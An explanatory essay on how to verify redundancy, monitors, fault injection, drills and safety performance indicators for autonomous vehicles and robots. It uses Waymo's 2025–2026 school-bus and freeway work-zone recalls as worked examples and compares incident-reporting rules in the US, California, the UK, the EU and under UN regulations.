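Knight and Leveson's result comes from one problem and short programs, the longest 1,004 lines. They concluded that a system combining several versions may be less reliable than theory predicts, but did not claim that the method never works. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

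The question has become practical again because language models make extra versions easy to produce, as *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. Versions written by one model, or by models with similar training data, may well share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose a main channel and its backup each fail once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million:

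0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from causes that disable both, such as a shared power supply. The joint failure rate is the rate of shared causes plus the rate at which the remaining failures coincide:

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.000051

The channels now fail together about 51 times in a million, and nearly all of these failures have a shared cause.

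| Share of failures with a common cause | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

A third channel exposed to the same causes would reduce the 51 only to 50, while halving the common-cause share to 2.5% would reduce it to 26. Designers therefore gain more by separating the channels than by adding more. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists software, communication, calibration and power as things that supposedly redundant parts may share.

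Nobody knows the true percentage in advance. To be 95% sure that two channels fail together less than once in a million demands, engineers would need about 3 million representative demands without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely high reliability that life-critical software needs. A safety case that multiplies the two channels' failure probabilities therefore assumes independence, which testing may never be able to confirm.

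### Monitors that fail silently

A monitor that has crashed raises no alarms, so it looks the same as a working monitor that has detected no problems. A common way to distinguish them is a heartbeat, a message that the monitor sends at regular intervals. If the message doesn't arrive, a separate component assumes that the monitor has failed and starts the fallback.

A heartbeat shows that the monitor's program is running and can send messages, but not that it can still detect anything. If the camera feed freezes on an ordinary street scene, the monitor may keep scoring that image as normal. A stronger check feeds the monitor a known bad input every few minutes and confirms that the alarm reaches the component that has to act. Passing shows that the whole chain works for that input, though the monitor may still miss other anomalies. The test alarm needs a label so that the car doesn't brake,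 and a bug in the code that reads the label could suppress a real alarm.

A monitor should not depend on the resource whose loss it has to report. According to AWS, some of Amazon's monitoring programs reserve all their memory when they start, so they can keep working when the server runs out.

Broken monitors can also raise false alarms that other components act on. Yuan and colleagues describe a storage system in which one user's computer had faulty memory and reported that almost every block of data it read was corrupted. The central server accepted the reports without checking them and marked the blocks as permanently corrupted, so all users lost access to a large amount of data. The server could have checked the stored copies itself before marking them.

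### Injecting faults

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose and observing the response. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) deals with robots that run on the Robot Operating System. It uses a small program to intercept messages from a laser scanner or camera and corrupt, delay or drop them, and a script to kill parts of the robot's software. The tool in *Failing Gracefully* (2026) adds mechanical faults, such as a dead motor, a loose joint or a failed gripper, which can be temporary or permanent.

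*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports tests that ran driving software on a real onboard computer and simulated the road. The table shows how often the car completed its task when the system dropped some camera frames.

| Task | 1% dropped | 5% dropped | 10% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Turning through a large curve | 100% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

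A team that tested only vehicle following would have concluded that the software tolerates lost frames well. The researchers also flipped single bits in the computer's registers. Errors in the control software, which acts directly on the steering and brakes, generally did more harm than errors in planning or perception.

These figures come from tests that people prepared by hand. Yuan and Kurdahi also trained a language model to write such tests, which they estimate cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes per type of fault. The tasks ranked in the same order in the generated tests, but at the highest drop rate the car completed 62% of overtaking runs, compared with 55% in the handmade tests. The generated tests are therefore useful for finding weak points but less suitable for measuring how severe they are.

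Another approach is to falsify the description of the scene that the car's control software receives. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) reports 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, about half of them with such errors. Missed vehicles, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and angular drift all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift significantly reduced the minimum distance between vehicles but did not produce a statistically significant increase in collisions, so a test that counted only crashes could have passed the car despite its smaller safety margin. Because this method bypasses the sensors and perception software, it can't show whether a monitor inside them would have detected the original fault.

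Fault injection can also help locate a weakness. *Alpha* (2026) compares a robot arm controlled by a language model with one controlled by a fixed script, in 150 trials. The two arms failed at identical rates when actuators slipped, perception was outdated or targets were out of reach. They differed only at the software interfaces, where the program converts commands into a set format and checks them. Without the scripted arm for comparison, engineers might have blamed the language model for the mechanical failures too.

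Some of the most useful injected faults are false reports of success. In *BT-Agent* (2026), a simulated robot may receive a false report that it has reached the right viewpoint, which tests whether it checks the result itself. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) injects bad orders, such as a route through a restricted region, and measures how often the safeguard wrongly rejects acceptable orders.

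A passed fault-injection test shows only that the system tolerated that fault at that moment and in that situation. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), an automotive system tolerated a delayed sensor signal during the first 120 seconds of a test, but the same fault caused unacceptable engine speeds between 175 and 375 seconds. A combination of two sensor faults also caused the system to change from safe to faulty behaviour.

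Testing every combination of faults soon becomes impractical. Suppose there are 20 types of fault, 10 starting times and 3 levels of severity, giving 600 cases. At 12 minutes per run, the time Yuan and Kurdahi assume, testing every case would take 120 hours, and testing all 179,700 possible pairs would take about four years. Yuan and colleagues (2014) suggest working backwards, starting with each piece of error-handling code and writing a test that reaches it. Injecting faults at random may never reach that code, because many failures need a rare sequence of events first, and 38% occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time.

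### Withholding types of anomaly

A monitor may do well in tests because its developers tuned it on the same kinds of anomaly. To check for this, they can leave one type, such as smoke, out of all training and tuning and use it only in the final test. They then repeat this with a different type.

A test is harder when whole types of scenario or fault are withheld from training, rather than only some combinations of them. Yuan and Kurdahi withheld 200 combinations of scenario and fault when they trained their test-writing model, which is a fair test of how it handles new combinations but easier than testing it on a completely new type of fault. The vision-language monitor had the harder kind of test, and it lost much of its accuracy on unfamiliar scenario types.

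Passing shows that the monitor can generalise to the types its developers withheld. Somebody still thought of these types, so the result is weaker evidence about true unknown unknowns. The number of types tested is also usually small. If a monitor catches all of 20 randomly chosen types, it could still miss up to 14% of such types, at 95% confidence.

### Using the fallback in normal service

Gabrielson suggests running the normal and fallback mechanisms continuously and choosing between their answers at random, so that a fault in either one shows up quickly. A robotaxi company could do something similar by having each car make its last stop of the day with the backup controller. A fleet of 3,000 cars would make about 1.1 million such stops a year, enough to reveal quite rare faults.

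This shows that the backup works with the current software and hardware, but not that it will work in an emergency, because the stops would all take place at low speed in a familiar depot. Ariane's backup unit also worked normally until it met the same unexpected value as the active one. Some of the forced stops should therefore take place on a test track, with a wet surface, a blocked camera or a failed main computer. A few should involve many cars at once, since Amazon's fallback caused an outage only when all the servers used it together.

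### Drills with operators

Drills test the people who are part of the fallback. A remote assistance centre can mix recorded scenes with known answers into its normal stream of questions, without telling the agents which scenes are recorded. Managers can measure how long the agents take, how often they are wrong, and whether they say so when a picture is too unclear to judge.

Small drills provide little evidence about rare mistakes. If an agent answers 300 test questions without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 correct answers in a row, so a company would have to combine the results of many agents. The test questions also add to the workload, so the centre should stop sending them when real requests start to queue.

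A good drill result shows that these agents can handle these scenes with the current staffing. It is much weaker evidence of how they would perform at the end of a long shift or in an emergency when hundreds of cars call at once, unless the drill includes those conditions. Announced drills are even easier because people prepare for them.

Companies should also test what their vehicles do when a person gives them a wrong answer. On a closed track, an agent could give a car waiting at a school bus the same wrong answer as in Austin. If the car drives past the bus, the company has found the weakness without putting children at risk.

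## Turning surprises into corrections

A weakness that turns up in a drill or on the road stays in every car of a fleet until engineers find the wrong assumption behind it, change the design and confirm that the change worked. This usually takes six steps:

1. The car logs the event, including what its sensors detected, what its software predicted and which version it was running.
2. Someone triages the log, which means deciding whether it shows an ordinary bug, a surprise or nothing of importance.
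3. Engineers replay the event and look for the assumption that failed.
4. They change the software, the operational design domain (ODD) or a procedure, and test the change on the recorded event and on ordinary driving.
5. The company releases the change, often to a few cars first.
6. Analysts watch the fleet to see whether the event happens again.

Waymo's trouble with school buses in autumn 2025 went through all of these steps, and the company described most of them in its recall report to NHTSA. The first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 8 kilometres an hour for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had folded its stop arm. Waymo found this through its own field monitoring. In October, engineers investigated why cars were passing stopped buses more often and traced the problem to a software release of 20 August.

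The features that keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles predated that release and had not caused this behaviour before. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' actions, and from the new predictions the software sometimes calculated that a car was in the bus's way. Each part may have looked fine on its own, so testing them separately could easily have missed the problem.

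On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November. That was 56 days after the first known event, and 38 of those days passed before the committee's decision.

NHTSA learned of the problem separately. It opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report that, also on 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a stopped bus while children were getting off. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that a fleet covering about two million miles a week had very likely had similar incidents before.

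### Safety performance indicators

Waymo's engineers looked for a cause because a rate had gone up. UL 4600, the safety-case standard, asks developers to plan for this by attaching safety performance indicators (SPIs) to the claims in their safety case. If an SPI crosses its threshold, the claim it is attached to is false or at least doubtful, even if the fleet has had no crashes. The developers then have to repair the design or the argument. They don't have to do so when an ordinary performance figure, such as the average waiting time for a ride, gets worse.

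A safety case for driving near school buses might use these SPIs:

| Claim | Measurement | Possible threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cars stay stopped for a loading bus | Illegal passes, counted by cameras on the buses | 3 in two weeks |
| Cars recognise an extended stop arm | Share of arms recognised at 50 metres | 99.5% |
| Remote agents answer correctly | Wrong answers to test questions about buses | 1 in 1,000 |

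The threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 loading buses a week and normally passes one in 5,000 of them illegally. It can expect 0.4 illegal passes in two weeks, and three or more will occur by chance in about 0.8% of two-week periods. If a new release raises the rate to one in 500, the expected number rises to 4, and the SPI has a 76% chance of crossing its threshold in the first two weeks.

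Researchers have also proposed computing safety performance indicators (SPIs) on board. A car could compare its actual braking at every stop with the braking its planner assumed, and count the shortfalls. It would need to transmit only the count and a few recordings, and it could lower its speed limit immediately if the count rose too high.

Rare events still require data from the whole fleet. If 2,000 cars encounter those 1,000 buses a week between them, each car meets one every two weeks on average, so no single car could detect a change in the rate. An onboard SPI also depends on the car's own perception, so a car that fails to recognise a stop arm won't count the bus it has just passed.

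Independent measurements can fill that gap. Koopman explains in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most of the reports came from Austin because its school buses carry automatic enforcement cameras. In Atlanta, someone had to see a robotaxi incident as it happened. The difference between the two cities' totals could therefore reflect their camera coverage more than how the cars drove.

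### Counting surprises

SPIs cover claims that somebody wrote down. Koopman's *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* proposes also measuring how often surprises arrive, to cover situations that nobody listed. This differs from counting disengagements, when a safety driver takes over or the system gives up, because many of those come from ordinary bugs. Analysts should examine each disengagement and count only the surprises.

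A rising rate of surprises may mean that the software has become worse at handling the unknown, or that the world has changed and the operational design domain (ODD) needs updating. A falling rate is good news, provided that people are still looking for surprises. If surprises occur every hour during testing, a company should expect about the same rate just after launch. Koopman would also want evidence that the vehicle usually recognises a surprise and responds safely.

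The arrival rate doesn't show how much engineers have yet to discover, because the same few surprises may keep coming back. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind:

P(new) ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all reports

If 200 reports include 30 kinds seen only once, the chance that the next report is of a new kind is about 30 ÷ 200 = 15%. This works because, if one of the 200 reports were removed at random, there would be a 15% chance that none of the other 199 was of the same kind. The next report is in nearly the same position, except that it is compared with 200 reports.

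If those 200 reports came from 10 million miles of driving, there was one surprise every 50,000 miles on average. At that rate, a fleet that drives two million miles a week would have about 40 surprises in that time, six of them new. The other 34 would be repeats. A company with a high share of repeats could gain more from fixing known problems faster than from searching for new ones.

With only 200 reports, chance can shift the estimate by several percentage points. The estimate also gives a harmless oddity the same weight as a near-fatal one. It assumes that future driving will resemble past driving, so a company should start a new count when it enters a new city or begins driving on freeways. If the heavy-tail argument is right, the share of new kinds will fall only slowly as mileage grows. Engineers can check this by recalculating the share after every few hundred reports.

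### Testing whether a fix worked

After a fix, a quiet month may be luck. Suppose a fault occurred 12 times in 10 million miles, a rate of 1.2 per million. If the fix did nothing and the events are independent, the chance of driving m million miles without one is:

e^(−1.2m)

At the old rate of 1.2 faults per million miles, the probability of seeing no faults falls to 5% after about 2.5 million miles (3.0 ÷ 1.2). If engineers see no faults over that distance, they can reject the old rate at the 5% level. If the fault occurs once, they need about 4 million miles in total.

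Rejecting the old rate is a low standard, since a fix that removed only a third of the events could pass with some luck. Stronger claims need more clean miles:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| The rate is lower than before | 2.5 million |
| The rate has at least halved | 5 million |
| The rate has fallen by at least 90% | 25 million |

The old rate is also an estimate, because 12 events could have come from a true rate well above or below 1.2. A test that allows for this uncertainty in both periods raises the first figure to about 2.8 million.

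Clustering matters more. If the 12 events came from only three road closures, each encountered by four cars, they count as three independent events. The rate is then 0.3 per million miles, and rejecting it takes 10 million miles without an event.

Miles may also be the wrong unit. A fleet can drive 25 million miles in July, when most schools are closed, without meeting a loading school bus. Counting encounters is better. If the cars met 3,000 loading buses without illegally passing any, that would show, at 95% confidence, that they illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000. The count should restart after any release that could affect this behaviour, because the August 2025 release introduced a fault that earlier driving could not have revealed.

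### School buses after the fix

Waymo finished installing its fix on 17 November 2025. The Austin school district said violations continued after the updates, with five in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. Some of the cars involved in November may not yet have had the fix, but Waymo says every affected car had it by December. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district called the updates "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

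On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo about 19 documented school bus incidents in Austin, including whether the company had a fix, whether it would file a recall, and whether it would suspend driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Koopman reports that Waymo declined to suspend driving at those times. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and the company filed the report on 10 December. Waymo told NPR that it expected later updates to fix the problem, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

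Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that the Austin count had reached 20 by early January. According to the NTSB, two more incidents followed on 12 and 14 January, the first after a remote agent gave a wrong answer. In November 2026 NHTSA opened its query into whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's explanation that most of the incidents had occurred after the date of the remedy.

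The original fix may have worked despite the repeats. It changed how the cars weigh holding up a bus against staying put, which could not have prevented a remote agent's mistake. Because a fix can remove one cause and leave others that produce the same result, a safety performance indicator (SPI) should count every illegal pass, whatever the reason, and engineers should treat the recall as a success only when that total falls.

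The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no citations for school bus violations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because the period includes the summer holidays and police don't cite every violation. The first known event, for example, did not lead to a citation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while Austin alone had documented 19 incidents by late November. Counts of the buses the cars met and the buses they passed illegally would be much better evidence.

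### Freeway work zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Within a year it had recalled its cars twice because they drove into closed lanes. The table lists the events of 2026 in order.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars in Phoenix pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned work zones, once on the first date and five times on the second; Waymo restricts freeway driving |
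| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| 16–29 June | The cars receive new software; freeway driving starts to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents occur in closed freeway lanes |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a work zone on US 101 near Burlingame |
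| 6 November | A car tries to pass a police traffic break; Waymo changes its operating limits to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways; Waymo suspends freeway rides in all its markets |
| 19–20 November | Waymo files and announces a recall of 4,488 cars |

The entries up to June come from Waymo's amended report to NHTSA. For the autumn, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the new recall notice, and *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) gives the dates of the incidents that led to the ban. The three cars near Burlingame are presumably included in the eight incidents counted up to 6 November.

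Waymo's June remedy improved the recognition of work zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards and made cars slow down when the software detected that they might be in one. It also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. In the first version of its report to NHTSA, filed before the remedy was ready, the company had promised little more than software improvements and "additional operational protocols".

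Neither version gives outsiders enough information to judge the repair. Waymo didn't say how many of the seven cars in May had failed to recognise the work zone and how many had prioritised other hazards.

The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three on each of two days in November. Several cars probably encountered the same closure. A fleet therefore needs a much faster loop alongside the six-step one. When the first car drives between cones, the company should be able to mark the place within minutes and route other cars around it, before anyone has diagnosed the software.

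The clustering also makes quiet periods less informative. Waymo's count for the second recall starts on 1 October, more than three months after freeway driving resumed. If the cars entered no closed lanes in between, the June fix would probably have passed a simple test based on miles.

The restriction of 6 November failed within three days. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that it was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to freeway closures. Such a limit works only if the company or the car knows which lanes are closed, and the cars had lacked that knowledge. California's ban is cruder but requires only a map that shows which roads are freeways.

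California also requires proof before the cars may return to freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles wants evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. In June, Waymo had decided for itself when to resume freeway driving. The company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. They can collect this evidence at much lower risk, especially if they seek out closures instead of waiting to encounter them.

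At the end of November, Waymo still had no software remedy for the closed-lane problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, writes that the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other recall filed that day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then temporarily obstructed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had completed the update for that recall on 6 November, two weeks before announcing the recall.

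### Fewer injuries despite repeated violations

Over the same period, Waymo published figures suggesting its cars are much safer than human drivers. According to Rivers, the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported that Waymo also claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians when it announced the school-bus recall. These are the company's own comparisons, and they depend on the choice of human benchmark.

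The trend has some outside support. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* mentions the newspaper's analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because the company had put more cars on the road.

A low injury rate is compatible with very bad behaviour in a rare situation. Suppose that human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and robotaxis have 0.8. Both meet 100 loading school buses in that distance. Humans pass 0.1% of them illegally, and robotaxis pass 1%, which is ten times as many. If one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child, the robotaxis' passes cause this many injuries per million miles:

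100 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.0001

This is far too small to be noticeable next to the 3.2 injury crashes that the robotaxis avoid. The tenfold difference is Koopman's estimate, from what he calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis, of how much worse Waymo's cars were than people at school buses. Waymo maintains that its cars were better than human drivers even before the fixes. The two sides could settle this by publishing the number of buses the cars met.

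A commenter on Koopman's post asked whether it is worth accepting cars that are worse in a few rare situations if they prevent many deaths and injuries overall. With the imaginary figures, replacing every robotaxi with a human driver would cause more injuries than it prevented. But a company has other options. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to keep away from school buses. Waymo also kept most of its business when it suspended freeway trips, since its cars were still making over half a million trips a week on surface streets.

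An average over past miles is also a poor guide to sudden changes. All the cars run much the same software, so a single bad release can change the behaviour of thousands of them within weeks. Koopman argues that if the school-bus failures were new, they undermine claims of safety based on accumulated miles, because those miles were driven on different software. In its recall report, Waymo dates the fault to the August release, which supports the premise that the failures were new.

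There is less evidence on deaths than on injuries because deaths are rarer. US traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, and Waymo passed 100 million miles only in July 2025. At the human rate, even 300 million miles would produce only three or four deaths, so one crash into a road crew could completely change the comparison.

### What keeps surprises from surfacing

Many surprises never reach an engineer, often because there are too many alerts. The imaginary monitor catches 95% of the minutes outside the design envelope and falsely flags 1% of normal ones. In a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, it would produce about 18,000 false alarms and 171 correct ones daily. If each alarm takes two minutes to review, the company would need about 75 people working full shifts to review them all. A random sample of 500 alarms would contain only about five correct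 ones.

The company can rank alarms by how much harm was possible and group those from the same place. If three cars raise an alarm at one junction within an hour, something there has probably changed. The company should still review a small random sample of the lower-ranked alarms, because the ranking reflects what its designers already consider dangerous.

People also dismiss events that end well. Koopman warns against ignoring surprises because they did no immediate harm, and recommends investigating near misses and even odd behaviour that seems benign. In its school-bus report, Waymo pointed out that no collisions had occurred and that the cars could still detect and avoid people. Both points matter, but the first is weak evidence of safety. Even if one illegal pass in 100 hit a child, the chance of getting through 12 passes without a collision would be:

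0.99¹² = 89%

Companies can keep the details of some surprises from outsiders. Because Waymo would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic during the San Francisco blackout, the city can't check whether later stops are shorter. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect some data, since competitors could use it to learn where a fleet operates and how many staff it needs. A regulator could still publish the number and length of stops by district without revealing each car's route.

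Secrecy also slows learning across the industry. A rival company can't test its own cars for a fault it has never heard of. Koopman sees industry-wide learning as a major benefit of the NTSB's school-bus investigation, whose recommendations will be public. But he expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, and the recommendations won't be binding. The NTSB has rated as unacceptable several of NHTSA's responses to its earlier recommendations on automated vehicles.

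### Who has to report what

Reporting laws determine which surprises the authorities learn about from required reports rather than from journalists or bus camera footage. The table compares the main reporting duties.

| Place | Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | NHTSA's Standing General Order, as amended in June 2025 | Crashes involving automated driving | Five days for severe crashes, monthly for most others |
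| US | Federal recall rules | The manufacturer decides that a safety defect exists | Five working days |
| California | Rules for companies testing automated vehicles | Any collision that causes damage, injury or death | 10 days |
| UK | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Set by regulations and by the conditions of each authorisation | Set in the same way |
| EU | Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles | Safety-critical occurrences and other listed events | Notification without delay, a report within a month, and yearly summaries |
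| UN | Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping | Critical incidents, including potential safety gaps | When they occur |

American crash-reporting rules produce a lot of data, and the California DMV (2026) had received 915 collision reports by 9 January 2026. But the rules don't cover a car that passes a school bus or drives through a work zone without hitting anything. Federal recall rules do cover such behaviour, but only once the manufacturer has decided that it amounts to a safety defect. In the school-bus case, the manufacturer decided this on 2 December, more than six weeks after NHTSA opened its investigation.

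The European rules are closer to a measure of surprise because the EU's list of reportable events includes driving outside the ODD and failing to reach a minimal risk condition, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The manufacturer still has to detect these events, and a car will not report leaving its ODD if it fails to detect that it has left. UN Regulation 157 covers a much narrower type of automation, in which a car keeps its lane and a driver must be ready to take over. UN negotiators have drafted a wider regulation for automated driving systems, which has its own requirements for in-service monitoring and reporting.

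Britain's law relies more on investigation. It provides for inspectors who look for the causes of incidents without assigning blame, much as air-accident investigators do, and makes it an offence for companies to withhold or misstate certain safety information. The detailed regulations determine how much near-miss data companies must hand over, and the government did not plan to have the full system in force before 2027.

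None of these rules requires companies to publish both how often their cars encountered a situation and how often they failed in it. If companies had to report both numbers for school buses and lane closures, a regulator could run the recurrence test itself instead of waiting for another video of a failure.
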